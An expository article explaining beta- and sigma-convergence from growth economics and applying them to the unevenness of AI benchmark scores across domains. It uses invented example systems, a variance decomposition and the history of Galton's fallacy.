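# Sigma-convergence and beta-convergence across AI capability domains

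## Two meanings of convergence, from national incomes to AI capabilities

Convergence is the narrowing of differences between units over time. Economists have studied it mostly in the incomes of countries and regions, and they use the word for two separate patterns. In beta-convergence, units that start behind grow faster than those that start ahead. In sigma-convergence, the spread between the units shrinks. Beta-convergence can continue for decades while the spread stays the same or widens.

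The same ambiguity arises when we ask whether an AI system is becoming more even if its weakest scores rise fastest. Researchers score AI systems on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for marking the answers. Each benchmark covers a capability domain, a broad kind of task such as mathematics, coding or vision. A system's capability profile is the list of its scores across domains at one date, and jaggedness is the unevenness of that profile. Some researchers now measure jaggedness with a single number, but searches found no published study that applies both of the economists' terms to the domains of an AI system. The definitions and cautionary cases therefore have to come from research on incomes, where economists have debated the two patterns since the early 1990s.

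### Four scores and a slope

Take two invented systems, A and B, with the same profile at a first test and different profiles a year later.

| Domain | First test (A and B) | A, a year later | A's gain | B, a year later | B's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 20 | 51 | 31 | 61 | 41 |
| Law | 30 | 57 | 27 | 47 | 17 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 63 | 23 | 53 | 13 |
| Coding | 50 | 69 | 19 | 79 | 29 |
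| Mean | 35 | 60 | 25 | 60 | 25 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 6.7 | | 12.0 | |

The two systems' mean scores improve equally. The standard deviation shows how far the scores typically lie from their mean. At the first test, the four scores differ from their mean by −15, −5, 5 and 15. The squares of these differences average 125, so the standard deviation is the square root of 125, or about 11.2. "Spread" means standard deviation unless otherwise stated.

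The catch-up slope, *b*, is the slope of the straight line that best fits the four domains' gains plotted against their starting scores. The best fit is the line with the smallest sum of squared vertical distances to the points. The slope is −0.4 for both systems, so along the line, a domain that started ten points higher gained four points less. The correlation, which runs from −1 to 1, measures how tightly the points follow a line, whatever its steepness. It is −1 for A, whose gains lie exactly on the line, and −0.41 for B, whose gains scatter widely around it.

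A and B have the same average gain and the same catch-up slope, and in both, the weakest domain gained the most. But A's scores became much more even, while B's became slightly less even. The difference is due to scatter around the catch-up line. In B, vision and coding each gained ten points more than the line implies, while law and mathematics each gained ten points fewer. This scatter widened the gaps between B's scores slightly more than the slope narrowed them. Reporting only that the weakest domain gained the most therefore doesn't show whether a system's scores became more even.

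### Why economists expected catch-up

Growth economists did not begin with a statistical pattern. They began with a reason why poor economies should grow faster, and it comes from the neoclassical growth model, which goes back to Robert Solow's work of 1956. In its usual form, output per worker is

$$y = A k^{\alpha}, \qquad 0 < \alpha < 1,$$

where *k* is capital per worker, *A* stands for the level of technology and α sets how strongly output responds to capital. Because α is below one, returns to capital diminish. With α at 0.35, a common value for machines and buildings, doubling the capital stock raises output by only about 27 percent. An economy with little capital therefore gets a lot of extra output from each unit it invests and grows quickly. As capital piles up, each further unit adds less and growth slows, until the economy reaches its steady state, the long-run path on which only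 technical progress still raises output per worker.

Barro and Sala-i-Martin (1992), in *Convergence*, turned this into something they could estimate. They worked with the natural logarithm of income, as growth economists generally do, because equal gaps in logs are equal ratios of incomes and a yearly change of 0.02 in the log is growth of about 2 percent. Near the steady state, they showed, the log gap between an economy and its long-run path closes at a constant proportional rate, which they called β. Take a group of economies with the same long-run path. For economy *i*, observed over *T* years, the average growth rate is then

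$$\frac{1}{T}\log\frac{y_{i,T}}{y_{i,0}} = a - \frac{1-e^{-\beta T}}{T}\,\log y_{i,0} + u_i ,$$

where *a* is a constant and *u* collects the shocks that hit that economy and not the others. This is the growth regression. It has the same form as the line through the four domains: growth on one side, starting level on the other.

The value of β depends heavily on how fast returns diminish. With α at 0.35 and standard values for the model's other parameters, Barro and Sala-i-Martin got a β of 12.6 percent a year, which would close half of any gap in five and a half years. Their estimate from the data was about 2 percent. Matching that estimate required raising α to about 0.8, which makes sense only if "capital" includes education and skills as well as machines. At 2 percent a year, according to Barro (2012) in *Convergence and Modernization Revisited*, half of an initial gap takes 35 years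 to disappear and nine tenths takes 115 years.

Economists use two sign conventions for β. In the formula above, β is the speed of convergence, so a positive β means that poor economies grow faster. It enters the formula with a minus sign, so the fitted line has a negative slope when β is positive. Other economists, including Kremer, Willis and You (2021) in *Converging to Convergence*, use β for the slope itself, so a negative β signals convergence. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's β of −0.0037 for a large group of countries therefore means that the richer ones grew slightly faster, while the −0.76 that *Converging to Convergence* reports for the decade after 2007 means that the poorer ones grew faster.

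The catch-up slope *b*, which relates the total change over a period to the starting level, also depends on the length of the period. It equals −(1 − e^(−βT)), where β is the annual speed of convergence and T is the number of years. A speed of 2 percent a year gives a slope of −0.18 over ten years and −0.63 over fifty, so two studies can find the same speed but report very different slopes.

### Absolute catch-up, conditional catch-up and spread

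The model implies that an economy grows faster the further it is below its own steady state, so a poor economy will not necessarily grow faster than a rich one. If all the economies in a sample share one steady state, the poorer ones are further below it, and a regression of growth on starting income alone will show catch-up. Economists call this absolute, or unconditional, beta-convergence. If steady states differ because schooling, government or saving habits differ, catch-up may appear only when the regression includes variables that stand in for those differences. This is conditional beta-convergence, in which each economy moves towards its own steady state, which may differ from the others'.

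Conditional beta-convergence can even widen the spread of incomes between economies. *Sigma Convergence versus Beta Convergence* (Young, Higgins and Levy, 2008) gives an example in which two economies start with identical incomes. One is already on its long-run path, while the other is far below its own, much higher path. The second economy then catches up with its path, as conditional beta-convergence requires, and a gap opens between the two.

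Sigma-convergence is a fall between two dates in σ, the standard deviation of log income across economies. Economists call a rise in σ sigma-divergence. Neither definition requires a model. Income is measured in logs so that σ reflects proportional gaps between countries. If every country's income doubles, those gaps don't change and σ stays the same, although the standard deviation in dollars doubles.

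*Convergence across States and Regions* (Barro and Sala-i-Martin, 1991) matches the two measures to different questions. Beta-convergence addresses how fast a particular poor economy is likely to approach the average, while sigma-convergence addresses how the whole distribution of incomes has behaved. In *The Wealth of Regions*, Sala-i-Martin illustrates the first question with basketball. The spread of rankings in a league cannot change, since there is always one first place and one last, but it still makes sense to ask how long a great team stays great or how quickly a bad one recovers. If pressed, he would choose beta-convergence as the more interesting measure. Milton Friedman and Danny Quah favored sigma-convergence, partly because they saw in the catch-up regressions an old statistical mistake known as Galton's fallacy.

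Choosing between the two meanings of convergence is easier for AI systems than it was for the economists. How soon a system will stop failing at vision tasks is a question about catch-up. Finding out whether its capabilities are becoming more even requires measuring their spread, however impressive the catch-up slope looks.

### States, prefectures and countries

The American states are the standard case in which both patterns appear. Barro and Sala-i-Martin compared personal income per head in 47 states and territories in 1880 with its average growth from then until 1988. The correlation was −0.93, which is unusually strong for economic data. With broad regional differences held constant, the estimated speed of convergence was 1.75 percent a year, with a standard error (the typical size of the estimate's chance error) of 0.46.

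The spread fell as well. In Sala-i-Martin's series, the standard deviation of log income across the states fell from 0.54 in 1880 to a low of 0.14 in 1976. A state one standard deviation above the average had about 70 percent more income than the average in 1880, and 15 percent more in 1976. Across Japan's 47 prefectures, the spread rose from 0.47 in 1930 to 0.63 by 1940, as military spending favoured the industrial regions, then fell to about 0.13 by 1978.

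The American decline was uneven. Between 1920 and 1930 the spread rose from 0.33 to 0.40. Farm prices had collapsed, and the farming states were already among the poorer ones. Barro and Sala-i-Martin's estimated speed of convergence turned negative for the decade, at −1.2 percent a year. When they added a measure of how much each state depended on agriculture, the estimate returned to 2.2 percent. Poor states were still gaining on others with similar economies, but a common shock hit most of the poor ones at once.

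Something similar happened between 1980 and 1988, when the spread rose from 0.15 to 0.19. With only region held constant, the estimated speed of catch-up for those years is practically zero. With the mix of industries also held constant, it is 1.96 percent, very close to the long-run figure, although the standard error of 1.06 makes this estimate imprecise. So even in the textbook example of convergence, the spread widened over eight years while conditional catch-up probably continued at its usual pace.

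Across countries, the gap between absolute and conditional catch-up becomes large. Barro and Sala-i-Martin ran the same regression on three samples, first with starting income alone and then with more variables added. The added variables were school enrolment, government consumption, political instability and a measure of distorted investment prices for the countries, and region, industry mix and college education for the states.

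| Sample | Period | Speed with starting income only (% a year) | Speed with further variables (% a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98 countries | 1960–1985 | −0.37 | 1.84 |
| 20 founding members of the OECD | 1960–1985 | 0.95 | 2.03 |
| 48 US states | 1963–1986 | 2.18 | 2.36 |

The right-hand column hardly varies. The left-hand column ranges from mild divergence to fast catch-up, in the order we would expect if the states have the most similar long-run prospects and the 98 countries the least similar. Sub-Saharan Africa shows how much the qualifier "conditional" matters. If its countries had been approaching the same path as the United States at 2 percent a year, their incomes should have grown by more than 6 percent a year between 1960 and 1985, but they grew by only 0.8 percent.

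The choice of sample can also create the appearance of convergence. Barro recalls that in the 1980s William Baumol reported absolute convergence since 1870 among 16 countries, all of which were rich by 1979. When Bradford De Long instead picked 22 countries by their income in 1870, the convergence disappeared. If a sample includes only countries that ended up rich, any that started poor must have grown fast. A set of AI benchmarks chosen after seeing which scores had risen would have the same bias.

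### Catch-up without a narrower spread

The country data also provide the clearest cases of beta-convergence without sigma-convergence. *The Classical Approach to Convergence Analysis* (Sala-i-Martin, 1995) applied both measures to 110 countries, the OECD members among them, American states, Japanese prefectures and regions within several European countries. All the smaller, more homogeneous groups showed absolute beta-convergence and a falling spread, while the 110 countries showed conditional beta-convergence and a rising spread. The speed of conditional catch-up was close to 2 percent a year in every group, so it did not indicate whether the spread was rising or falling.

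Quah argued in *Empirics for economic growth and convergence* (1996) that the same 2 percent rate could appear across such different samples for reasons unrelated to economic growth. He still found convergence across the American states unambiguous.

A longer record shows a third outcome, catch-up with no trend in the spread. Barro estimated conditional convergence speeds of 1.7 percent a year in a panel of 80 countries since the 1960s and 2.4 percent in a panel of 34 countries whose data begin between 1870 and 1896. Yet the standard deviation of log income stayed reasonably stable across the 25 countries with data from 1870, and he saw no conflict between the two findings. The result depends on which countries are in the sample. The spread has fallen since the late 1970s across 34 countries that include China and India, two very large poor countries that joined the world market and grew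 fast. The fall is larger when countries are weighted by population. In a capability profile, the equivalent choices are which domains to include and how much weight to give each one.

Young and colleagues provide the largest sample and the sharpest contrast. They used income per head in 3,058 American counties in 1970 and 1998. They estimated conditional catch-up at 2.4 percent a year (95 percent confidence interval 2.2 to 2.6) with a simpler method, and at 6.6 percent with one that corrects for some statistical biases. Over the same years, the standard deviation of log income rose from 0.2728 to 0.2887. This increase of just under 6 percent is small, but with so many counties it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

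The same pattern appears within states. The spread between counties fell significantly in only two, Kansas and Oklahoma, and rose significantly in 24. Sixteen of those 24 also showed significant catch-up. In California, the estimated speed of catch-up was 4.6 percent a year, twice the national figure, but the spread between counties doubled from 0.165 to 0.333.

Young and colleagues also looked at the shape of the distribution, which helps explain how this can happen. It was nearly symmetrical in 1970, but by 1998 it had a sharper peak and a long right tail. They suggest that most counties may have moved closer together while a minority of rich ones pulled away, enough to raise the overall standard deviation. Their Gini coefficient, another common measure of inequality, fell by about 1 percent over the same period, so the direction of a change this small can depend on the measure used.

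### A pattern that changed after 1990

These patterns can change over time. Kremer and colleagues repeated the cross-country test for absolute convergence with 25 more years of data, using a moving ten-year window instead of a fixed 1960 start. Incomes diverged at 0.5 percent a year between 1985 and 1995 but converged at 0.7 percent a year between 2005 and 2015. The spread of incomes has been falling since the early 2000s. The fall began slightly after the turn in the catch-up slope, as expected, because each slope is dated by the start of the ten years it covers.

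This convergence came partly from rich countries slowing down and partly from poorer ones speeding up. The richest quarter of countries grew fastest in the 1980s and slowest after 2000, while growth in the other three quarters picked up. A catch-up slope alone cannot separate these two causes. Among the richest 40 percent of countries, catch-up had once been strong but stopped in the most recent decade.

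Daron Acemoglu and his co-author Molina disputed the finding in a comment, *Converging to Converge?*. They attributed it to the absence of country fixed effects, terms that give each country its own permanent level in the regression. With those terms included, the apparent change in the pattern disappears. Kremer and colleagues accept that in this specification countries have returned to their own levels at 10 percent a year or more throughout. But they reject the specification for this purpose because the fixed effects absorb the differences between countries whose persistence is in question. They seem right on this point, since how quickly countries return to their own levels is little evidence of whether those levels are getting closer together. The dispute doesn't affect the fall in the standard deviation, which can be computed without a regression.

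### What carries over to a capability profile

The definitions apply to AI fairly easily if domains replace countries and benchmark scores replace log income. Beta-convergence then means that domains that start with lower scores gain more, and sigma-convergence means that the standard deviation of scores across domains falls.

The economic argument for convergence does not transfer to AI capabilities. American states share a currency, a legal system and a labour market, and the neoclassical model explains why they should approach similar incomes. There is no comparable reason to expect vision and mathematics scores to approach a common value, so it is safer to start by assuming conditional catch-up, in which each domain approaches its own long-run level. The 2 percent rule also has no counterpart in AI.

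Capability scores also differ from income data in two practical ways. A dollar is worth roughly the same in Ohio and Texas, but a score of 50 percent may represent very different amounts of ability on a mathematics benchmark and a vision benchmark. Young and colleagues also had over three thousand counties, while a published capability profile may have fewer than a dozen domains, so a single score can change the comparison. In the four-domain example, changing B's coding gain from 29 points to 9 would reduce its later spread from 12.0 to 5.5 and make B the more even system instead of the less even one.

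## How catch-up and spread are linked mathematically

A group's final spread depends on its earlier spread, the catch-up slope and the scatter of its units around the catch-up line. One equation links these quantities exactly and explains why systems A and B could share a slope of −0.4 but finish with such different profiles.

### Splitting the final variance

Write $x_{i0}$ for the score of domain *i* at the first date and $x_{i1}$ for its score at the second. The best-fit line through the gains is

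$$x_{i1} - x_{i0} = a + b\,x_{i0} + u_i ,$$

where *a* is a constant and $u_i$ is the part of the gain that the starting score does not predict. Moving $x_{i0}$ to the right-hand side gives

$$x_{i1} = a + (1+b)\,x_{i0} + u_i .$$

Now subtract from each term its average across the domains. The constant drops out, and the $u_i$ already average zero because the line is a least-squares fit. With a tilde for distance from the mean, this leaves

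$$\tilde{x}_{i1} = (1+b)\,\tilde{x}_{i0} + u_i .$$

The last step is to square both sides and average over the domains. Squaring a sum produces a cross term, here $2(1+b)$ times the average of $\tilde{x}_{i0}u_i$. That average is zero, because if the leftovers still rose or fell with the starting score, a line with a different slope would fit better. So

$$V_1 = (1+b)^2\,V_0 + V_u ,$$

where $V_0$ and $V_1$ are the variances of the scores at the two dates (the squares of their standard deviations) and $V_u$ is the variance of the unexplained part.

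The first term captures the compression from catch-up. With *b* at −0.4, the line puts each domain at 60 percent of its old distance from the mean, which cuts the variance to 36 percent of its old value. The second term can only add to the spread. Economists usually call the $u_i$ shocks, but they need not be random. They can include the effect of a developer's decision to train harder on coding, or curvature in the relationship that a straight line misses.

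System A started with a variance of 125 and had no scatter. Its final variance is therefore 0.36 × 125 = 45, and its standard deviation is 6.7. In B, the unexplained parts are 10, −10, −10 and 10, which have a variance of 100. B's final variance is therefore 45 + 100 = 145, and its standard deviation is 12.0.

The equation is exact for any number of units, even four, as long as *b* and $V_u$ come from the fitted line. Young and colleagues write it with an approximation sign because they start from a model in which shocks are independent of initial income, and in a finite sample the actual shocks are only roughly uncorrelated with initial income. Smith (2024), in *Econometric aspects of convergence*, derives the equation the same way, using deviations from the mean, but his preprint prints the factor 1 + *b* where it should have $(1 + b)^2$.

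### How much scatter a slope can absorb

The spread narrows if $V_1$ is smaller than $V_0$, which requires

$$V_u < \left[1-(1+b)^2\right]V_0 .$$

If the initial variance is 1 and the slope is −0.3, catch-up compresses the variance to 0.7² = 0.49. Shocks can then add up to 0.51 before the variance exceeds its initial value.

| Shock variance | Final variance | Final standard deviation | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|
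| 0.20 | 0.49 + 0.20 = 0.69 | 0.83 | narrower |
| 0.51 | 0.49 + 0.51 = 1.00 | 1.00 | unchanged |
| 0.80 | 0.49 + 0.80 = 1.29 | 1.14 | wider |

A negative slope is thus not sufficient for the spread to fall, but it is necessary. Since $V_u$ is never negative, the variance can fall only if $(1+b)^2$ is below one, which rules out any *b* of zero or more. Furceri (2005), in *β and σ-convergence*, proved that beta-convergence is necessary for sigma-convergence, and Wodon and Yitzhaki (2006), in *Convergence forward and backward?*, derived the result independently. If the spread across a system's domains has fallen, its weaker domains must have gained more on average.

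Some studies report a slope and a correlation but no spread. A formula that O'Neill and Van Kerm (2008), in *An Integrated Framework for Analysing Income Convergence*, take from the economist Peter Hart is useful here:

$$\frac{V_1}{V_0} = \frac{(1+b)^2}{r^2} ,$$

where *r* is the correlation between initial and final levels. When 1 + *b* and *r* are positive, the spread falls only if 1 + *b* is smaller than *r*. In the three cases above, 1 + *b* is 0.7 throughout, while *r* is 0.84, 0.70 and 0.62. For system B, 1 + *b* is 0.60 and *r* is 0.56, so its spread widened. (The correlation of −0.41 given earlier for B relates gains to starting scores, so it is a different number.)

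It also helps to look at the variance of the gains themselves. The final level is the initial level plus the gain, so

$$V_1 - V_0 = V_{\text{gain}} + 2b\,V_0 .$$

B's gains have a variance of 120, and 2*b* times 125 is −100, which leaves the increase of 20. Duval Hernández, Fields and Jakubson (2015) show in *Changing Income Inequality and Panel Income Changes* that *b* must be negative if the variance rises by less than the variance of the gains. When gains are uneven, their variance is large, so a zero or positive *b* requires a large rise in variance. This helps explain why the initially poorest gain the most in almost every income study they review that follows the same people or countries, although inequality rises in about half of cases and falls in the other half.

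### Catch-up that never ends

Now let the process repeat, with the same slope and a fresh set of shocks of the same variance in every period:

$$V_t = (1+b)^2\,V_{t-1} + V_u .$$

The variance stops changing when compression removes exactly as much as the shocks add. Setting $V_t = V_{t-1} = V^*$ and solving gives the long-run variance,

$$V^* = \frac{V_u}{1-(1+b)^2} .$$

Subtracting this from both sides of the previous equation gives $V_t - V^* = (1+b)^2(V_{t-1}-V^*)$. If $b = -0.3$, the variance closes 51 percent of the remaining gap to $V^*$ each period, whether it starts above or below $V^*$.

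| Shock variance | Start | After 1 period | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| 0.51 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.29 | 1.43 | 1.50 | 1.57 |
| 0.51 | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 0.89 | 1.00 |

In the bottom row, the group's variance starts below its long-run level and rises, although the expected slope is −0.3 in every period. Young and colleagues suggest that this happened to the American counties, either because incomes in 1970 were closer together than the counties' long-run paths, or because the shocks of 1970 were by chance unusually similar and those of 1998 unusually varied. The constant case in the second row leads people into Galton's fallacy, because laggards keep gaining on leaders while the spread stays the same.

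Slow catch-up can coexist with a very large permanent spread. At the economists' rate of 2 percent a year, 1 − (1 + *b*)² is only about 0.039, so the long-run variance is about 25 times the variance of one year's shocks, and the long-run standard deviation is about five times theirs. The variance approaches its long-run level faster than any single unit closes its gap. Its distance from that level halves in about 17 years instead of 35, because it shrinks by a factor of (1 + *b*)² each year rather than 1 + *b*.

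Catch-up can also take time to reduce the spread. In *Beta and Sigma Convergence Across Countries*, Mendez estimates a negative slope for 84 countries over the decade from 2000, but the variance of log income rose slightly from 1.894 in 2000 to a peak of 1.918 in 2008 before it fell. He attributes the delay to growth shocks that offset the catch-up.

The long-run variance requires much stronger assumptions than the two-date equation. The slope and the shock variance must stay constant, and the shocks must be independent across units and over time. A shock that hits the laggards together, as falling farm prices hit the poorer American states in the 1920s, changes the fitted slope for that period instead of $V_u$. Nobody has shown that successive AI models share a constant slope or shock variance, so $V^*$ can indicate what might happen but is a poor basis for forecasting a capability profile.

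### Domains with different long-run levels

So far every unit has been heading for the same level. Suppose instead that domain *i* has its own long-run level $m_i$ and closes a fraction *c* of the remaining gap in each period:

$$x_{i1} - x_{i0} = c\,(m_i - x_{i0}) + u_i .$$

This is conditional beta-convergence. Suppose law starts at 30 with a long-run level of 60, and coding starts at 40 with a long-run level of 90. With *c* at 0.3 and no shocks, law gains 9 points and coding gains 15. Each closes 30 percent of the gap to its own long-run level, but the distance between them grows from 10 points to 16, and it will end at 30. Regressing the gains on the starting scores alone gives a slope of +0.6. Conditional catch-up therefore doesn't guarantee a negative *b*, and the variance equation must use the slope on starting level alone.

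If the shocks are independent of the long-run levels, the variance eventually settles at

$$V^* = V_m + \frac{V_u}{1-(1-c)^2} ,$$

where $V_m$ is the variance of the long-run levels. Faster catch-up shrinks the second term and leaves the first untouched. A system whose vision ability levels off well below its mathematics ability will stay jagged however quickly each domain gets to its own ceiling.

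Smith concludes that sigma-convergence is theoretically interesting mainly when units share a long-run level and a speed of adjustment. Otherwise, a change in variance combines the effects of starting positions, shifts in long-run levels and each unit's speed of adjustment, which makes it harder to explain why the spread changed.

### Overtaking

The squared factor hides the sign of 1 + *b*. Once *b* falls below −1 the sign turns negative, and the line takes units that started behind to positions ahead of the former leaders. For two units that start ten points apart, with no scatter, the outcomes are:

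| Slope *b* | Later gap | Order |
|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 7 | same |
| −1.0 | 0 | level |
| −1.5 | 5 | reversed |
| −2.0 | 10 | reversed |
| −2.5 | 15 | reversed |

If the slope is below −2, laggards overtake the leaders by more than they had trailed them, so the spread widens even without shocks. Young and colleagues limit their proof to slopes between −1 and 0 because slopes below −1 would make log income swing back and forth, which makes little economic sense, although their model remains stable down to −2.

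With only two units, a straight line passes through both points exactly, so $V_u$ is zero, and the spread can grow despite a negative slope only when *b* is below −2. In an example from Duval Hernández and colleagues, incomes of 5 and 20 become 25 and 5. The poorer person gains 20 and the richer one loses 15, so the slope is −35/15, or about −2.3, and the gap grows from 15 to 20.

O'Neill and Van Kerm go further and argue that catch-up without a narrower spread always requires overtaking. This is correct for the measures they use, which are built on the Gini coefficient. They calculate the later Gini twice, once with countries ranked by their later incomes and once with the earlier ranking kept. The second figure, the concentration coefficient, lets them split the change exactly:

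$$\Delta G = R - BC .$$

*BC* is the reduction in the Gini due to faster growth among the initially poor, and *R*, which is never negative, is the amount that re-ranking adds back. In the example with incomes of 5 and 20, *BC* is 0.633 and *R* is 0.667, so the Gini rises by 0.033, from 0.300 to 0.333. If there is no overtaking, *R* is zero, so catch-up in this sense must lower the Gini. The split also works when growth does not follow a straight line.

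The argument fails for the slope and the standard deviation once there are three units. Suppose three domains go from 40, 50 and 60 to 61, 62 and 80. No domain overtakes another. The slope is slightly negative, at −0.05, because the weakest domain gains 21 points and the strongest gains 20. But the middle domain gains only 12, which leaves the top score well above the other two, and the standard deviation rises from 8.2 to 8.7. The Gini falls from 0.089 to 0.062. Checking for changes in rank therefore cannot replace calculating the spread.

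### One scale and one set of units

The necessity result holds only if the gain, the starting level and the variance are all measured on the same scale. Duval Hernández and colleagues prove it for any increasing transformation of income, including dollars, logs and shares of the mean. The result can fail when analysts mix scales. For example, if incomes of 1 and 5 become 3 and 8, the richer person gains more dollars (3 against 2), so the dollar slope is positive. But relative inequality falls, because the richer person goes from having five times as much to less than three times as much. Using one scale throughout removes the conflict, since the dollar gap widens with a positive dollar slope and the log gap narrows with a negative log slope.

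*Revisiting the Relationship between β and σ Convergence* disputes that beta-convergence is necessary for sigma-convergence, but its apparent counterexample depends on how spread is measured. Using data on 136 countries from 1950 to 2008, the study finds no absolute catch-up, but it does find sigma-convergence when it measures spread by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of income divided by its mean. The sigma-convergence disappears when it uses the standard deviation of log income instead. Growth regressions use logs, so only the second measure tests the theorem, and that result is consistent with it. Dalgaard and Vastrup (2001), in *On the measurement of s-convergence*, had already shown that two popular measures of spread can lead to opposite conclusions on the same country data because they weight individual countries' growth differently.

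Weights have to match as well. A slope that counts every domain equally says nothing certain about a spread that counts mathematics twice.

Finally, the data must form what economists call a balanced panel, with the same units at both dates. System A's scores in its four domains ended with a standard deviation of 6.7. If its developer had added a fifth, harder domain at the second date and A had scored 10 on it, the standard deviation would have been 20.9, even with the other four scores unchanged.

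## Galton's fallacy

Economists use the term Galton's fallacy for the mistake of concluding from the catch-up slope alone that units are drawing together. Laggards can keep gaining on leaders while the spread stays the same. The fallacy is named after the Victorian scientist Francis Galton, who discovered the pattern that causes it, regression to the mean. Units with extreme values at one date tend to be less extreme at another, whether earlier or later.

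### Tall parents and tall children

Galton's first evidence came from sweet peas. He sent seeds of seven sizes, from 15 to 21 hundredths of an inch across, to friends around Britain and measured the seeds their plants produced. The offspring averaged 17.5 hundredths for the largest parent seeds and 15.3 for the smallest. He estimated that each extra unit of diameter in the parent added only a third of a unit to the offspring.

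Galton also wanted human evidence, so he offered prizes for family records. In *Regression towards Mediocrity in Hereditary Stature* (1886), he compared the heights of 928 adult children with those of their parents, 205 couples in all. ("Mediocrity" meant the average.) He multiplied women's heights by 1.08 to make them comparable with men's, then averaged each couple's heights into a "mid-parent" height. The population average was 68¼ inches. When the mid-parent height was three inches above that, the children were on average only two inches above it.

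Galton then read the same table in the other direction. Men three inches above average had mid-parents only one inch above it. Inverting the first result would have put those mid-parents four and a half inches above average. He explained that most very tall men come from couples who are only slightly tall, because very tall couples are so rare.

Galton argued that the children of unusually tall or short parents tend to be closer to average height than their parents because they also inherit from remote ancestors, who are average as a group. But this cannot explain why the parents of unusually tall or short children also tend to be closer to average than their children, since children do not pass height back to their parents. Both results follow from the imperfect correlation between parents' and children's heights, whatever its cause.

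Galton saw that regression seemed to imply a shrinking population of tall and short people, and he asked why each generation nevertheless had as many of them as the last. He answered that two processes balance, one "concentrative" and the other "dispersive", and he wrote the balance as

$$v^2\,\frac{p^2}{2} + f^2 = p^2 .$$

Here *v* is the regression ratio of two thirds. Half the population lies within *p* = 1.7 inches of the average, and half the children of similar mid-parents lie within *f* = 1.5 inches of their own average. The left side comes to 0.64 + 2.25 = 2.89, which is 1.7 squared. This is the variance equation again, with compression in the first term and fresh scatter in the second, so Galton did not commit the fallacy named after him.

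The *p*² is halved because averaging two unrelated heights halves the variance. *Regression towards the mean* (Bland and Altman, 1994) notes that the children and the mid-parents had the same mean but different ranges. The children's heights were about 40 percent more spread out than the mid-parents', although the children of extreme couples were less extreme than their parents. This difference in spread is the only reason Galton's two ratios differ.

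### From equal spreads to a negative slope

The fallacy is easiest to see when the spread is the same at both dates. The argument has four steps:

1. The standard deviation is σ at the first date and σ at the second.
2. The correlation *r* between the two dates is below 1.
3. The slope from regressing the final level on the starting level is *r* times the ratio of the two standard deviations. The ratio is 1, so the slope is *r*.
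4. The change is the final level minus the starting level, so the slope from regressing the change on the starting level is *r* − 1, which is negative.

If *r* is 0.7, the catch-up slope is −0.3, even under the first step's assumption that the spread has not narrowed. A negative slope is therefore not sufficient evidence of narrowing. The second step assumes very little, because *r* equals 1 only if every unit keeps its exact relative position.

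By the same reasoning, regressing the same change on the final level gives a slope of 1 − *r*, or +0.3. Units that finished high gained the most, which would prove divergence if the first regression proved convergence. But whether two sets of scores differ in spread cannot depend on which set goes on the horizontal axis. The sign flips because the first regression sorts units by their initial level and the second by their final level. Many units that start at the bottom are having a bad spell, and most of those recover, while many that finish at the top are having a good spell, and most of those had lower scores before.

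A third invented system, C, has the same starting scores as A and B, and the same average gain.

| Domain | First test | A year later | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision | 20 | 55 | 35 |
| Law | 30 | 45 | 15 |
| Mathematics | 40 | 75 | 35 |
| Coding | 50 | 65 | 15 |
| Standard deviation | 11.2 | 11.2 | |

Vision has overtaken law, and mathematics has overtaken coding. The weakest domain gained 20 points more than the strongest, and C is exactly as uneven as before. Here are all three systems with the regression run both ways:

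| System | Correlation between dates | Slope on starting score | Slope on final score | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | −0.40 | −0.67 | 11.2 → 6.7 |
| C | 0.60 | −0.40 | +0.40 | 11.2 → 11.2 |
| B | 0.56 | −0.40 | +0.48 | 11.2 → 12.0 |

The systems can be told apart using both slopes, but not from the first slope alone. If *r* is positive, the sum of the two slopes is negative when the spread narrowed, zero when it stayed the same and positive when it widened. In A, even the slope on the final score is negative, which happens only when the spread narrows enough to outweigh the bias from sorting on the final score.

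### Secrist's businesses

In 1933 Horace Secrist, a professor at Northwestern University, published *The Triumph of Mediocrity in Business*. Wainer (2000) describes it as a book built on regression to the mean, with more than 200 charts and tables. Secrist found that firms with the highest earnings a decade earlier were doing only a little better than average, and that poor performers had risen to slightly below average. He took this for an important economic tendency that might help explain the Great Depression.

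The statistician Harold Hotelling reviewed the book the same year. Secrist had sorted firms into groups by their values in the first year and then followed the group averages. Hotelling wrote that these averages would have diverged if Secrist had sorted the firms by their values in the last year. He said the "real test" of convergence would be a consistent fall in variance among individual firms, not among group averages.

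Hotelling (1934) set out the mathematics in a published letter after Secrist objected to the review. Suppose the variance among firms never changes, the correlation between successive years is *r*, and the firms are sorted into narrow groups by this year's values. By next year, the variance among the group averages will have shrunk to *r*² times its original value. If *r* is 0.7, the variance falls to 49 percent of what it was, and the averages lie 30 percent closer to the overall mean. The other 51 percent of the variance is now within the groups. The firms in each group started out nearly identical and have since drifted apart, but a chart of group averages does not show this.

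By then Hotelling accepted that Secrist had not meant to claim that firms were becoming more alike. But he thought the rest of the thesis was trivial, and compared the book to "proving the multiplication table by arranging elephants in rows and columns".

### Friedman's second plot

Nearly sixty years later, Hotelling's former student Milton Friedman found the same mistake in the convergence literature. His example in *Do Old Fallacies Ever Die?* (Friedman, 1992) came from the economic historian Jeffrey Williamson's review of *Productivity and American Leadership*, a book by Baumol, Blackman and Wolff. The review reproduced a chart of 16 industrialized countries, in which those with lower output per hour of work in 1950 grew faster between then and 1979. Williamson said the chart confirmed convergence, but Friedman replied that it did not.

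Friedman plotted the same growth rates against output per hour in 1979. Japan and the United States still fitted convergence, even though this plot is biased against it. Among the other 14 countries, the slope was positive but statistically insignificant. He counted this as some support for convergence, because regression to the mean alone would have produced a much closer positive relationship. Adding the two slopes for the invented systems relies on the same comparison.

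Friedman thought the book's conclusion was probably right. Another of its charts plotted the coefficient of variation across the 16 countries from 1870 to 1979, and the long decline it showed was the kind of evidence Hotelling had asked for. But the chart does not resolve De Long's objection to the choice of countries, because measuring the spread directly does not correct a biased sample.

Friedman suspected that this was the most common fallacy in the statistical analysis of economic data. One example was the belief that small firms create most new jobs. The studies he had seen sorted firms by size in the first year, as Secrist had. He had yet to see the results with firms sorted by their final size, or by their average size over the period. Sorting by the average is a good suggestion because it favors neither the start nor the end. If the spread is the same at both dates, the slope of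 the change on the average of the two levels is exactly zero.

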